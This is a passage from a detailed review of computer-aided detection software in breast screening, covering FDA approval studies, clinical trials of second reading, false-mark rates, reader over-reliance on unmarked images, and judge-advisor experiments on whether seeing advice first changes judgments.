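Both manufacturers ran studies in which every reader read the cases with and without the software. The QVCAD figures below are from Innolitics' *QVCAD SYSTEM*, and the PowerLook figures are from FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2017).

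| | QVCAD | PowerLook |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Breast ultrasound | Tomosynthesis |
| Readers | 18 | 20 |
| Cases, with cancers in brackets | 185 (52) | 240 (61) |
| Change in area under the ROC curve | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.044 to +0.016 | −0.012 to +0.030 |
| Average time saved per case | 71 seconds | 19.6 seconds |

The makers of second-reader software had argued that it would help radiologists find more cancers. The makers of QVCAD and PowerLook set out to show that radiologists would read faster without becoming much less accurate. They decided in advance that the largest acceptable loss in the area under the ROC curve was 0.05. Both devices met this standard, but the QVCAD result is compatible with a loss of up to 0.044.

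The PowerLook study had several weaknesses. The readers knew that they were being timed and that the software was meant to save time, which may have encouraged them to hurry. FDA pointed out that the analysis did not link each reader's speed to accuracy, so a fast wrong reading carried no penalty. iCAD had also excluded 50 cases because the radiologist who established the correct answers disagreed with the clinic's assessment, and some benign cases lacked the follow-up FDA required. FDA wrote that these problems would have prevented approval if iCAD had not done further analyses. The cases were also unusual, since even without the software, readers recalled 47% of the women who did not have cancer.

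The study offers a small test of how far readers neglect unmarked targets, because thirteen of the cancers appeared only as calcifications, which PowerLook doesn't detect. Readers found 88.1% of them without the software and 87.3% with it, a difference of about two detections in 260 readings. This is reassuring, but the FDA warns radiologists to search for calcifications themselves. They may be less careful about unmarked masses, which they expect the software to find.

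In 2017, FDA was more cautious about missed cancers than it had been with Second Look. It warned that radiologists might rely too heavily on the absence of a software finding, examine the original images too little and miss cancers they would otherwise have found. It considered this risk mitigated because the radiologist always makes the final decision. This protects better against false marks than missing ones, because radiologists make no decision about areas they haven't looked at.

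Other studies found smaller time savings. In *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound*, eight readers needed an average of 133 seconds per examination with the software and 158 without, a saving of 15.7%. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time in breast tomosynthesis*, average reading time fell from 41 to 36 seconds, or 11%. The saving was 19% when readers had a flat overview image they could navigate from, and 4% when they did not. Easier navigation through the stack of slices may therefore account for much of the time that concurrent reading saves. Ordinary mammograms have no such stack, so they offer less room for this kind of saving.

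When FDA approved PowerLook, it noted that no other concurrent-reading software existed for ordinary mammograms or tomosynthesis. Transpara, ScreenPoint Medical's mammography software, followed on November 21, 2018, according to Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK (TM)*.

### Reclassification and the reading protocol

In January 2020, an FDA order moved detection software for mammograms and breast ultrasound, along with some software for chest and dental X-rays, into a less strictly regulated class. Manufacturers no longer needed premarket approval and could instead file a premarket notification showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

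The regulation text in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER* covers software that directs attention to parts of an image "during interpretation". It does not prescribe second or concurrent reading, but the manufacturer must describe in the label the intended reading protocol and the user training that covers it. The device is not meant to replace a radiologist's review, recommend a diagnosis or perform triage.

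Manufacturers must also use measures of diagnostic accuracy to test whether the device improves readers' performance when they follow the instructions. On its face, this requires more than the QVCAD and PowerLook studies showed, since neither demonstrated an improvement in accuracy.

In nonbinding guidance on reader studies, reissued in September 2022, FDA advises manufacturers to test the reading order they intend users to follow. FDA also asks them to use clinical practice to justify any special rule about changing the first interpretation after seeing the marks. The 2002 instruction to keep every unmarked finding is such a rule.

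A hospital has to check the reading protocol of each product it buys. If radiologists turn on a second-reader device's marks as soon as they open the images, they can't assume that the results of its sequential study still apply.

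## What second reading achieved in breast clinics

R2's studies for the first approval suggested that second reading would help radiologists find about 10% more cancers. Clinics adopted the software before anyone had checked this on a large scale. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, was paying for CAD by 2002, and radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms in 2008. Studies from those years had conflicting results.

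### The favourable comparisons

Freer and Ulissey (2001) screened 12,860 women in Texas, reading each mammogram first without the software's marks and then with them. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the radiologists found 41 cancers alone and 49 with the software, a gain of 19.5%, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. That is about 19 extra recalls for each extra cancer, but the gain is based on only eight women.

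Matthew Gromet's study was much larger. His practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, had two radiologists read every screening mammogram until 2003, when it switched to one radiologist with CAD. Gromet compared 112,413 double-read film mammograms with 118,808 that were each read by one radiologist using R2's ImageChecker CAD system (Yee, 2008, *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*). The same nine radiologists did the first reading in one group and the CAD reading in the other.

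| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| Two readers | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008) presented this as evidence that CAD is more sensitive than double reading. But two readers found more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader with CAD. The sensitivity with CAD is higher because fewer cancers were diagnosed in total in that group, about 4.6 per 1,000 compared with 5.1 in the double-reading group. If both groups had 5.1, the 4.20 found with CAD would be a sensitivity of about 83%, barely above that of the first reader alone. The first readers also knew that a colleague would read the same mammograms after them, which may have made them less careful than a radiologist who works alone.

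*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes CADET II, the British trial led by Fiona Gilbert, as an equivalence trial, which tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. Of the 31,057 women, 28,723 had their mammograms read both ways, so the two methods were compared mostly on the same women. One reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06, according to AuntMinnie (2008), while the recall rate was half a percentage point higher with CAD.

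The two methods together found 8.0 cancers per 1,000, so each missed about one per 1,000 that the other caught. Cardiovascular Business reported the same pattern from a follow-up study. CADET II is good evidence that software could replace the second reader in a British clinic. It is weaker evidence about American clinics, where the usual alternative to software was one radiologist reading unaided, because the trial had no such group.

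### The unfavourable comparisons

Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 US clinics between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted CAD in that period. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. The drop in specificity means 30 more false recalls per 1,000 healthy women, about six times the increase in work-ups in ROSE-2, the approval study for Second Look. Sensitivity rose, but the increase was not statistically significant, according to Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*.

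Critics objected that radiologists had used CAD for only 7% of the mammograms and that one group of radiologists read with it and another without it. The radiologists who used CAD also had little practice with it, averaging 821 CAD readings each according to Yee, compared with 13,201 for Gromet's radiologists.

In 2011 Fenton's group published a study of 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women, which addresses the complaint about sample size. Yeager reports in *In CAD We Trust?* that clinics using CAD had lower specificity and no better detection than clinics without it, and that the invasive cancers they found were no smaller or less advanced.

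Both of Fenton's studies used film. Elodia Cole and colleagues tested two CAD systems on digital mammograms from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST). Fourteen radiologists read 300 cases with one system, and 15 read another 300 with the other. Half of the cases in each set were cancers. Neither system significantly changed the radiologists' performance (Yee, 2014, *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*). According to Health Imaging, the radiologists had room to improve but rarely changed a decision after they saw the CAD marks.

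Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it in ordinary practice between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. The ASCO Post reports that CAD was associated with a higher detection rate for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts, but not for invasive cancer.

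Of the 271 radiologists, 107 used CAD for some mammograms but not others, according to NEJM Clinician. In this group, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD as without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). A radiologist who finds 87% of cancers without CAD would therefore find about 78% with it, though the interval runs from 67% to just under 87%. The mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD, so the women whose mammograms were read with it may have had cancers that were harder to see.

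### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared CAD with. Freer and Ulissey compared radiologists' readings with CAD to the same radiologists' readings without it a few minutes earlier. CADET II compared one reader using CAD with two readers. Fenton and Lehman compared readings with and without CAD that came from different women, and often different radiologists, in different clinics or years.

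Robert Nishikawa, who led the study of clinically missed cancers, argued that comparing detection rates before and after CAD is introduced will hide a real benefit. In his example, reported in AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011), 100 new cancers appear each year. Radiologists find 80 of them and the next screening catches the 20 they missed, so they find 100 a year. CAD then halves the misses. In the first year with CAD, radiologists find 90 new cancers and the 20 left over from the year before, 110 in all. From the second year on, only ten are left over, so the total returns to 100, the same as before CAD, even though some women are diagnosed earlier.

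In his review, before-and-after studies found an average of less than 2% more cancers after clinics introduced the marks. In seven studies where radiologists read each case first without the marks and then with them, sensitivity rose by 9.3%, close to what R2 had predicted, and recalls rose by 12.4%.

The argument is sound for detection rates, and it probably explains some of Gromet's small gain over single reading and Lehman's identical figures. It explains less of Lehman's result for sensitivity, because a cancer that surfaces in the year after a clear screening counts as a miss. If the marks had helped readers find cancers they would otherwise have overlooked, there should have been fewer such misses. Nishikawa also said that before-and-after studies should look for smaller and less advanced cancers. Fenton's group did that in 2011 and found no improvement.

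Comparing a radiologist's readings before and after seeing the marks has its own bias, because a careless first pass inflates the apparent gain. Nishikawa described radiologists in a busy clinic doing a "cursory read", looking at the marks and only then reading properly. He thought radiologists in a study might also do the opposite and read with extra care, to avoid being embarrassed by the software. CADET II guarded against a careless first pass by withholding the marks in a small fraction of cases, and readers knew this could happen.

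Differences in equipment also matter, but they don't clearly separate the favourable results from the unfavourable ones. Gromet's radiologists used ImageChecker versions 3.2 and 5.3 on film, and CADET II used version 8.1, so the favourable results came from several generations of one product. The digital systems in Cole's study helped no more than the film systems in Fenton's.

### Thousands of false marks for each useful one

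Yeager reports that a typical system of the time averaged about one false mark for every two images. A four-image mammogram therefore had about two, or about 2,000 false marks per 1,000 women.

If six in 1,000 women have cancer, a radiologist with a sensitivity of 85% will miss an average of 0.9 cancers. Suppose the software marks 63% of these, as Second Look did with missed cancers in its approval study. The radiologist then gets 0.57 useful marks per 1,000 women, or one for every 3,500 false marks. Nishikawa's rougher estimate was one for every 2,000.

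Gromet's radiologists each read about 9,500 mammograms a year. At these rates, a radiologist with that workload would see about five useful marks a year among 19,000 false ones. Nothing on the screen distinguishes the useful marks from the false ones, and the radiologist may not learn for a year or more that a dismissed mark was on a cancer.

Radiologists are therefore right to dismiss nearly every mark. A radiologist who acted on just 1% of the false marks could recall up to 20 more healthy women per 1,000. In Freer and Ulissey's study, radiologists rejected 97.4% of marks and still found eight more cancers. But radiologists seem only slightly able to pick out the few marks that matter. In the experiment by Nishikawa and colleagues, they ignored 71% of the correct marks. Their sensitivity rose by 9.9% with the marks and their recalls by 12.1%, a pattern similar to what would appear if they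 had simply become a little more willing to recall women. A measure of how well they told cancers from harmless spots rose only from 0.641 to 0.659, which chance could explain (P = 0.06).

Clinical records also include marks that radiologists dismissed. Georgian-Smith and colleagues, in *Blinded comparison of computer-aided detection with human second reading in screening mammography* (2007), reviewed 6,381 mammograms that a radiologist had read alone and then with CAD. AuntMinnie's *CAD vs. radiologist second reads* (2007) describes two lesions in that study that the software marked and the radiologist dismissed.

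In a British trial for the National Health Service, fifty readers judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with ImageChecker's marks and once without, at least a week apart. The marks did not significantly change average sensitivity or specificity. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) reanalysed the individual decisions. Without marks, the readers missed the cancer in 741 of 2,994 readings of cancer cases, and 314 of those misses were on cancers that the software marked correctly. If the readers had acted on every correct mark, the miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%.

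On cancers that the software marked correctly, readers changed from a wrong decision to a right one 147 times and from right to wrong 113 times, a net gain of 34. It's hard to see how a correct mark could have caused the 113 losses, so most of them, and many of the 147 gains, probably reflect the ordinary inconsistency of people judging the same film twice. On cancers that the software missed, readers changed from right to wrong 89 times and from wrong to right 73 times. Overall, they made 18 more correct decisions with the marks than without them, out of nearly 3,000.

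The marks also tended to help with cancers that most readers found anyway and to hurt with those that more than about 60% of readers missed, although the developers wanted them to help with the cancers that readers often miss.

### Treating an unmarked mammogram as clear

When software marks most healthy women's mammograms, one without marks stands out. In each of the British trial's three sets of cases, ImageChecker left 23% to 41% of normal mammograms unmarked, but only one or two of the 15 to 25 cancers. If those shares held in screening, with six cancers per 1,000 women, a woman with an unmarked mammogram would have a cancer risk of roughly 1.4 per 1,000. A radiologist therefore has some reason to be reassured by the absence of marks, despite the label's instruction to give it no weight.

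The British readers behaved as if they understood this. On normal mammograms with no marks, their false recall rate was six percentage points lower with the software than without it. The danger is that they apply the same reasoning to cancers the software has missed.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested this with 60 cases chosen so that the software would often fail. Of the 30 cancers among them, the software had marked 10 correctly, marked only the wrong place on 11, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers from the earlier trial, who knew the software as fairly sensitive, read the cases with its output. Nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds of the cancers.

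The readers had the films on a viewer and a paper copy of the mammogram with the marks printed on it. They were told to read the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, as in second reading. But the paper was in front of them throughout, and they didn't have to record a first judgment. It is unknown how many looked at the marks early.

Sensitivity was so low that the researchers had 19 other readers go through the same cases without the software.

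| Share of readings in which the cancer was recalled | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked cancers | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| No marks at all | 21% | 46% |

Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. When Alberdi and colleagues excluded them, readers with the software still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers than readers without it (33% versus 54%) and fewer of the wrongly marked ones (55% versus 67%).

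The comparison is weaker than it looks, although these figures are often quoted as a measure of how much a missing mark harms the reader. The two groups were different people, and only six of the 19 readers without the software were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 with it. The group with the software also did worse on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped, and cleared slightly more of the healthy women. Either difference could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the readers with the software may have been less willing to recall anyone.

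By a rough calculation, a stricter group of readers could explain most of the pattern, unless the software itself had made them stricter. Recall of correctly marked cancers fell from 90% to 81%, which cuts the odds of recall by about half. If the odds fell by the same proportion for visible cancers in the other two categories, readers would recall about 49% of the wrongly marked ones and 36% of those without marks. The observed figures were 55% and 33%. The change in false recalls in the earlier trial is better evidence that missing marks influence readers, because the same readers in that trial worked both with and without the software.

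Missing marks could do harm in two ways. Readers might search a mammogram less thoroughly if it has no marks, or they might notice something doubtful and dismiss it because the software hasn't marked it. The researchers who watched readers in the trial and in everyday screening saw the second, with some readers citing the lack of a mark as a reason not to recall. Alberdi and colleagues thought less thorough searching was plausible but found no evidence of it in their data.

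Readers also seem to give little weight to the software's false alarm rate when it calls a mammogram negative. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists estimated the chance of cancer from the software's result and its error rates, but they considered the false alarm rate only when the result was positive. It matters in both cases. If two systems miss the same share of cancers, a negative result is less reassuring from the one with more false alarms.

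### Departures from the labelled order

In practice, readers also used marks as evidence, although the label assumes that marks only direct attention and that the radiologist judges what is there. One reader told the observers that she would probably have let a case go without the mark but would now probably recall the woman, even though the spot didn't look like a mass to her. A later analysis of the readers' notes from the trial, reported by AuntMinnieEurope, found that marks made readers more suspicious of a spot as well as more likely to notice it. When a radiologist in the audience heard that this effect was unintended, he replied that it was exactly what CAD is for.

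The same notes show that in 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the reader had pointed to something other than the cancer. A software mark in the wrong place can therefore lead to the recall of a woman who has cancer, and if a study counts only recalls, this will be recorded as a detection by the software.

There is less evidence on how often radiologists looked at the marks before finishing their own reading. Nishikawa's account of the cursory first read is informed opinion, not measurement. Fenton's and Lehman's databases recorded whether a clinic used CAD on a mammogram, but not when the radiologist looked at the marks. The best evidence that the first pass is less thorough is still the laboratory study by Du-Crow and colleagues, whose participants were not radiologists.

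### Old software, poor compliance or the order itself

Supporters of second reading can argue that these studies show what happens when clinics use poor software carelessly. The software is indeed at fault for the false marks. If it made a tenth as many, a radiologist would see one useful mark for every 350 false ones and have more reason to take each mark seriously. Nishikawa also believed that radiologists could learn to use the marks better if clinics reviewed the cancers the radiologists had missed and showed them which ones the software had marked.

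Better software may not solve the whole problem, however. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study of current AI, found 45 readings in which the second reader missed a cancer. In 13 of them, the AI had correctly flagged the cancer but the reader dismissed the flag. The AI's role was concealed in six of those 13 readings, so distrust of computers can't be the only reason for the dismissals.

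The reply about compliance is a good one, because second reading cannot lower sensitivity when radiologists do it properly. If the loss among Lehman's 107 radiologists is real, it must come from rushing the first pass, looking at the marks too early or dropping findings, not from the labelled procedure itself. The unchanged specificity supports the same conclusion. Acting on the marks under the one-way rule would have lowered specificity, so the radiologists either hardly acted on them or also used them to drop findings.

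But a clinic's results depend on the procedure its radiologists actually follow, and an instruction may not be enough to change that procedure. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) found that telling people about the drawbacks of CAD beforehand did not change how much they relied on it. A stronger warning with fuller instructions did reduce their over-reliance.

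None of the large clinical studies compared second reading with another order using the same software, so they can't show that a different order would have done better. The studies that recorded readings before and after the marks appeared come closest to testing second reading as the label describes it. They found a modest increase in cancers detected and a slightly larger increase in recalls. Readers may have ignored marks partly because of the order, since people are often reluctant to revise a first answer. Nishikawa's experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of so many false marks, because no reader saw the marks from the start.

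Alberdi and colleagues proposed changing the software to make it impractical to depart from the protocol, and occasionally inserting made-up cases with wrong marks to remind readers what the software misses. Both measures would protect the reader's own search and judgment, but they would not help a radiologist recognise the five useful marks among the 19,000 in a year.

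## Advice before or after one's own judgment: the judge-advisor experiments

A radiologist who has already decided that a mammogram is normal may be reluctant to change their mind when a mark appears. Psychologists have studied this reluctance in tasks that involve no search, such as guessing the year of a historical event or the calories in a food. In their standard experiment, called the judge-advisor system, one person (the judge) makes the decision and another (the advisor) gives an opinion. The experimenter controls whether the judge answers before seeing the advice.

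In judge-advisor experiments, the judge and advisor usually never meet. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and describe the typical laboratory procedure. Participants answer a set of quantitative questions, see what one or more anonymous peers answered, and then revise their own answers. Researchers use the same three steps to study machine advice, as Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) did with panels of AI advisors in *More Isn't Always Better*.

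### How far a judge moves

The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that a dish has 200 calories, hears the advisor's estimate of 300, and settles on 230. The judge has moved 30 of the 100 calories towards the advice, so the weight is 0.3. Staying at 200 would give 0, switching to 300 would give 1, and averaging the two estimates to get 250 would give 0.5.

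The formula needs an initial estimate, which is missing when the judge sees the advice first. Suppose the advisor says 300 and the judge then answers 260. A judge who would have said 200 alone has moved 60% of the way to the advice, while one who would have said 260 anyway hasn't moved at all. To compare the two orders, researchers therefore have to check whether answers across a group are closer to the advice on average when judges see it first.

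*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* points out that a judge can also use advice without changing their estimate. Someone who guesses 200 and hears 205 may keep the 200 but feel surer of it. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, therefore distinguish changes in a person's best guess from changes in the probabilities the person gives to other values.

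*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, judges moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

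If the advisor is as accurate as the judge and their errors are independent, the best weight to give the advice is 50%. Most people give a peer's advice less than that, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. But the meta-analysis can't show whether people discount advice less when they see it before making their own judgment. It included only studies that calculated the weight of advice, so all the judges had answered before seeing the advice.

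### Advice seen first

In Sniezek and Buckley's (1995) *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, judges answered general knowledge questions with two possible answers. Some answered before they saw the choices of two advisors, some saw those choices first, and some had to rely on the advice alone. According to Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, judges who saw the advice before answering were more overconfident than those who answered first, meaning that their confidence exceeded their accuracy by more.

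Koehler and Beauregard point out a weakness in that comparison. Each judge rated confidence in their own final answer, and the answers may have differed in accuracy between the groups. In Koehler and Beauregard's three experiments, everyone rated the same thing.

Students estimated the years of 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. Half of the judges guessed before seeing another student's estimate and half guessed after. Everyone then gave the probability that the true year fell within a certain range around that estimate. By then both groups had their own knowledge and the same kind of advice, so if judges treat advice simply as information, the order should not affect their confidence.

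Judges who saw the advice first were slightly more confident than those who answered first. In the first experiment, with 120 students, they gave the range an average probability of 53.1% of containing the true year, compared with 48.1% for those who answered first. The range contained the true year only 18.5% of the time, so both groups were far too confident. The difference was smaller in the second experiment, 54.3% against 50.9%. Some of the judges who saw the advice first also rated how much it had influenced them, and the most common rating was the maximum of 10. Thinking about the influence made no significant difference to their estimates or their confidence.

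In the third experiment, 88 students gave two estimates for each event, their own and a final one that could take the advice into account. Students who had already seen the advice had to say what they would have guessed without it.

| Average distance from the advisor's estimate | Own estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge answered first | 172 years | 108 years |
| Judge saw the advice first | 96 years | 73 years |

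The judges who saw the advice first could not reconstruct an independent guess. Their "own" estimates were already as close to the advice as the other group's final estimates, which used it openly. A few very large errors inflate the averages, but the medians are also close, at 20 and 21 years. The judges who saw the advice first then moved towards it again, effectively counting it twice. In this second step they gave it an average weight of 0.32, compared with 0.38 among judges who had answered first, a difference that chance could explain, so they were not deliberately favouring the advice.

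Koehler and Beauregard call the result an illusion of confirmation. The judge takes the advice's agreement with their own view as support, although the advice helped to produce that view. Such agreement is good evidence only if the judge's first estimate was independent of the advice. The closeness of the "own" estimate to the advice statistically accounted for the whole difference in confidence between the groups. This doesn't prove that closeness caused the difference, since a judge who finds a year plausible for some other reason will both guess near it and trust an advisor who names it. But Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt also found that judges' confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to their first estimate.

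### A first answer that is hard to give up

*Seeking advice* describes one explanation for discounting, which is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for someone else's. If so, a judge with no opinion should make better use of advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) tested this in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* by preventing some judges from forming an opinion.

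The judges estimated the calories in 20 foods. In the first study, with 67 students, one group knew what each food was, made a guess and then saw five other people's guesses. The other group, the "blindfolded" judges, saw a letter in place of the food's name, along with six guesses from people who had known what it was.

| Average error in calories | Judges who knew the food | Blindfolded judges | Simple average of the guesses shown |
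|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: knowing group guessed before seeing advice | 76.2 | 66.0 | about 55 |
| Study 2: knowing group gave no first guess | 76.0 | 66.1 | about 54 |
| Study 3: blindfolded group later learned the food | 78.2 | 63.9, then 66.2 | about 57 |

Advice helped the judges who knew the food, whose first guesses in Study 1 had been off by 91.2 calories. But they kept their first guess unchanged more than half the time. With six opinions available, they did about as well as if they had averaged two randomly chosen guesses, which would have given an error of 74.1 calories. The blindfolded judges weighted the six guesses more equally. They were less confident than the judges who knew the food, but more accurate.

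In Study 2, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested whether people cling to an answer because they have had to record it. This time the judges who knew the food saw the advice straight away and gave only a final estimate. Their average error was almost the same as in Study 1. Although the two figures come from separate experiments, there is no sign that seeing the advice first made these judges more accurate. People apparently form an opinion as soon as they know what the question is about, and then favour the advice that agrees with it.

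In Study 3, the blindfolded judges made an estimate from the advice and then learned what the food was. They changed their estimates in about 80% of cases, yet remained more accurate than judges who had known the food from the start. Learning its name raised their average confidence from 44% to 60% without making them any more accurate.

These studies therefore don't show that people use advice better whenever they see it first. The benefit came from weighing the advice before forming any opinion about the food. A radiologist could do this only by studying the software's output without the mammogram. The blindfolded judges also had several guesses of similar quality to combine, and with only one they could have done little more than repeat it.

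Judges may get some of the benefit even when they can form their own opinion. In *When guessing what another person would say is better than giving your own opinion*, the same two researchers propose that judges discount advice less when they answer from another person's point of view.

### Moving away from good advice

Seeing advice first does not always draw people towards it. In five studies reported in *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015), judges who saw the advice first gave fewer answers close to it than judges who guessed first and then revised.

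In one of these, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph and could earn a bonus for guessing within three years. Half saw advice on the age before they saw the photograph. The researchers told everyone that the advice was another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group, which is usually more accurate than one person's. Those who saw the advice first trusted it less and tended to choose an age slightly above or below it. In another study, judges who saw the advice first were more likely to evaluate it unfavourably and to search for further cues.

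This looks like the opposite of what happened with the historical events. The difference may come from how far people's unaided guesses would have been from the advice. On the history questions, half of the unaided guesses were at least 50 years from the advisor's, so the advice could move people's answers a long way. With faces, many people would have guessed within a few years of the median anyway. Someone who guesses 41 and then hears 40 takes the advice as confirmation and settles near it, whereas someone who hears 40 first may look for reasons it is wrong and end up at 44.

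The judge's mental process is less clear. Judges may start from the advice and adjust in one direction until they reach a number that seems plausible. But *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from a starting number in only one direction. This counts against that explanation, not against the finding.

In a study of 1,232 people, bad advice did pull judgments towards it. Some people received extreme advice, for example that a man of 40 was 20 or 60, and those who saw it before guessing stayed too close to it and became less accurate. When the advice was good, those who saw it first lost some accuracy by moving away from it. People who guessed first were more accurate overall, though either order was better than no advice. The researchers recommend reaching one's own conclusion before asking for advice.

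### When each error costs more

A judge who answers first may give the advice too little weight, and a judge who sees it first may give it too much. Which does more harm depends on who is more accurate. Suppose that a judge's unaided estimates of dates have a typical error of *J* years and the advisor's a typical error of *A* years. Neither consistently guesses too early or too late, and their errors are independent. If the judge gives the advice a weight of *w*, the typical error of the combined estimate is

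√[(1 − *w*)²*J*² + *w*²*A*²]

and the best weight is *J*² / (*J*² + *A*²). Typical error here means the root mean square, which counts large errors more heavily than a simple average does.

The third experiment by Koehler and Beauregard suggests rough values for *w*. Judges who answered first closed 37% of the average distance to the advice. Judges who saw the advice first ended up 58% closer to it than the independent guesses were. The table rounds these weights to 0.4 and 0.6 and gives the judge an unaided error of 10 years.

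| Advisor's typical error | Judge answers first (*w* = 0.4) | Judge sees advice first (*w* = 0.6) | Best possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 (*w* = 0.8) |
| 10 years | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.1 (*w* = 0.5) |
| 20 years | 10.0 | 12.6 | 8.9 (*w* = 0.2) |

When the advisor is twice as accurate as the judge, sticking to a first answer is the worse error, and seeing the advice first helps correct it. Koehler and Beauregard raise this possibility themselves. When the advisor is only half as accurate, a judge who sees the advice first does worse than one who ignores it. When the two are equally accurate, the order makes no difference in this example, and either weight gives an error within about 2% of the best.

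This example can mislead, as the photograph studies show. Seeing the median guess first made judges' estimates worse, because they moved away from it instead of towards it. Going by the top row of the table, it should have helped, since the median guess should be better than most judges' own guesses.

The example also gives every piece of advice the same weight, but a judge with an independent answer can use that answer to recognise bad advice. Suppose the judge would guess 42 for the man of 40, and the advisor says 60. A judge who has already written down 42 may dismiss the advice and be wrong by two years. If the judge sees the advice first and it gets a weight of 0.6, the answer is about 53, an error of 13 years. In the photograph studies, people who guessed first tended to ignore advice that was far from their guess. This helps a judge whose own guess is good, but a judge who guesses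 60 and ignores an advisor's 40 remains wrong by 20 years.

Loss of independence can also mislead a third person who combines the two opinions. Suppose judge and advisor each have a typical error of 10 years and a supervisor averages their estimates. If seeing the advice first moved the judge's estimate 44% of the way toward the advisor's, as in the history experiment, the advisor's opinion makes up 72% of the average. The average then has a typical error of 7.7 years, compared with 7.1 if the opinions were independent. The supervisor will also see more agreement than the two opinions justify. An arbitrator who compares a radiologist's report with the software's score faces the same problem if the radiologist saw the score first.

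Answering first doesn't guarantee independent advice either. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, studied people who mention their own estimate when they ask for advice, as in "Do you think eight weeks is enough?" The advisor's answer then shares some of the seeker's error, so averaging the two helps less. If the errors of two equally accurate people have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the typical error from 10 years to only 8.7. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people are more likely to reveal their estimate when asking for advice if they have thought the problem through first. Detection software that analyses only the image avoids this problem because it doesn't receive the reader's opinion.

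### From estimates to searches

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online volunteers, who made each decision within minutes and with little at stake. Kämmer and colleagues excluded applied research on medical advice from their review, so the review's conclusions may not apply to radiologists. Experiments on machine advice to professionals address that question more directly.

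Discounting advice is a mistake only if the advice deserves more weight than it gets. In the history and calorie experiments, the advisors were people like the judges, so ignoring them wasted good information. Almost all the marks from the old mammography software were false, so radiologists who dismissed nearly all of them were not necessarily clinging to a first opinion. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel say that suspending judgment matters less when the judge knows more than the advisors.

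Another difference is that a judge can choose a date between two estimates, while a radiologist must either recall a woman or not. Averaging can therefore help only where readers rate their suspicion on a scale or someone combines the scores afterwards. The reluctance to revise probably does carry over to yes-or-no decisions. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt in which people who had first chosen one of three options made less use of other group members' opinions.

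The judge-advisor experiments differ from image search most in what the judge sees. Koehler and Beauregard could assume that both groups of judges ended up with the same information, because seeing another student's date did not remove anything the judge knew about the event. In an image search, early marks also affect where the reader looks, so two radiologists with the same mammogram and the same marks may have seen different parts of the breast by the time they decide, and weighing the advice against their own opinion afterwards cannot make up for that difference.

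## Provisional readings before machine advice

The judges who guessed a date before hearing advice kept more of their own opinion, which protects against bad advice but also reduces the benefit of good advice. Designers of medical software can create the same situation by hiding its output until the reader has recorded a provisional answer. This is close to second reading, except that the first answer goes on record and the reader may withdraw findings as well as add them.

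### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

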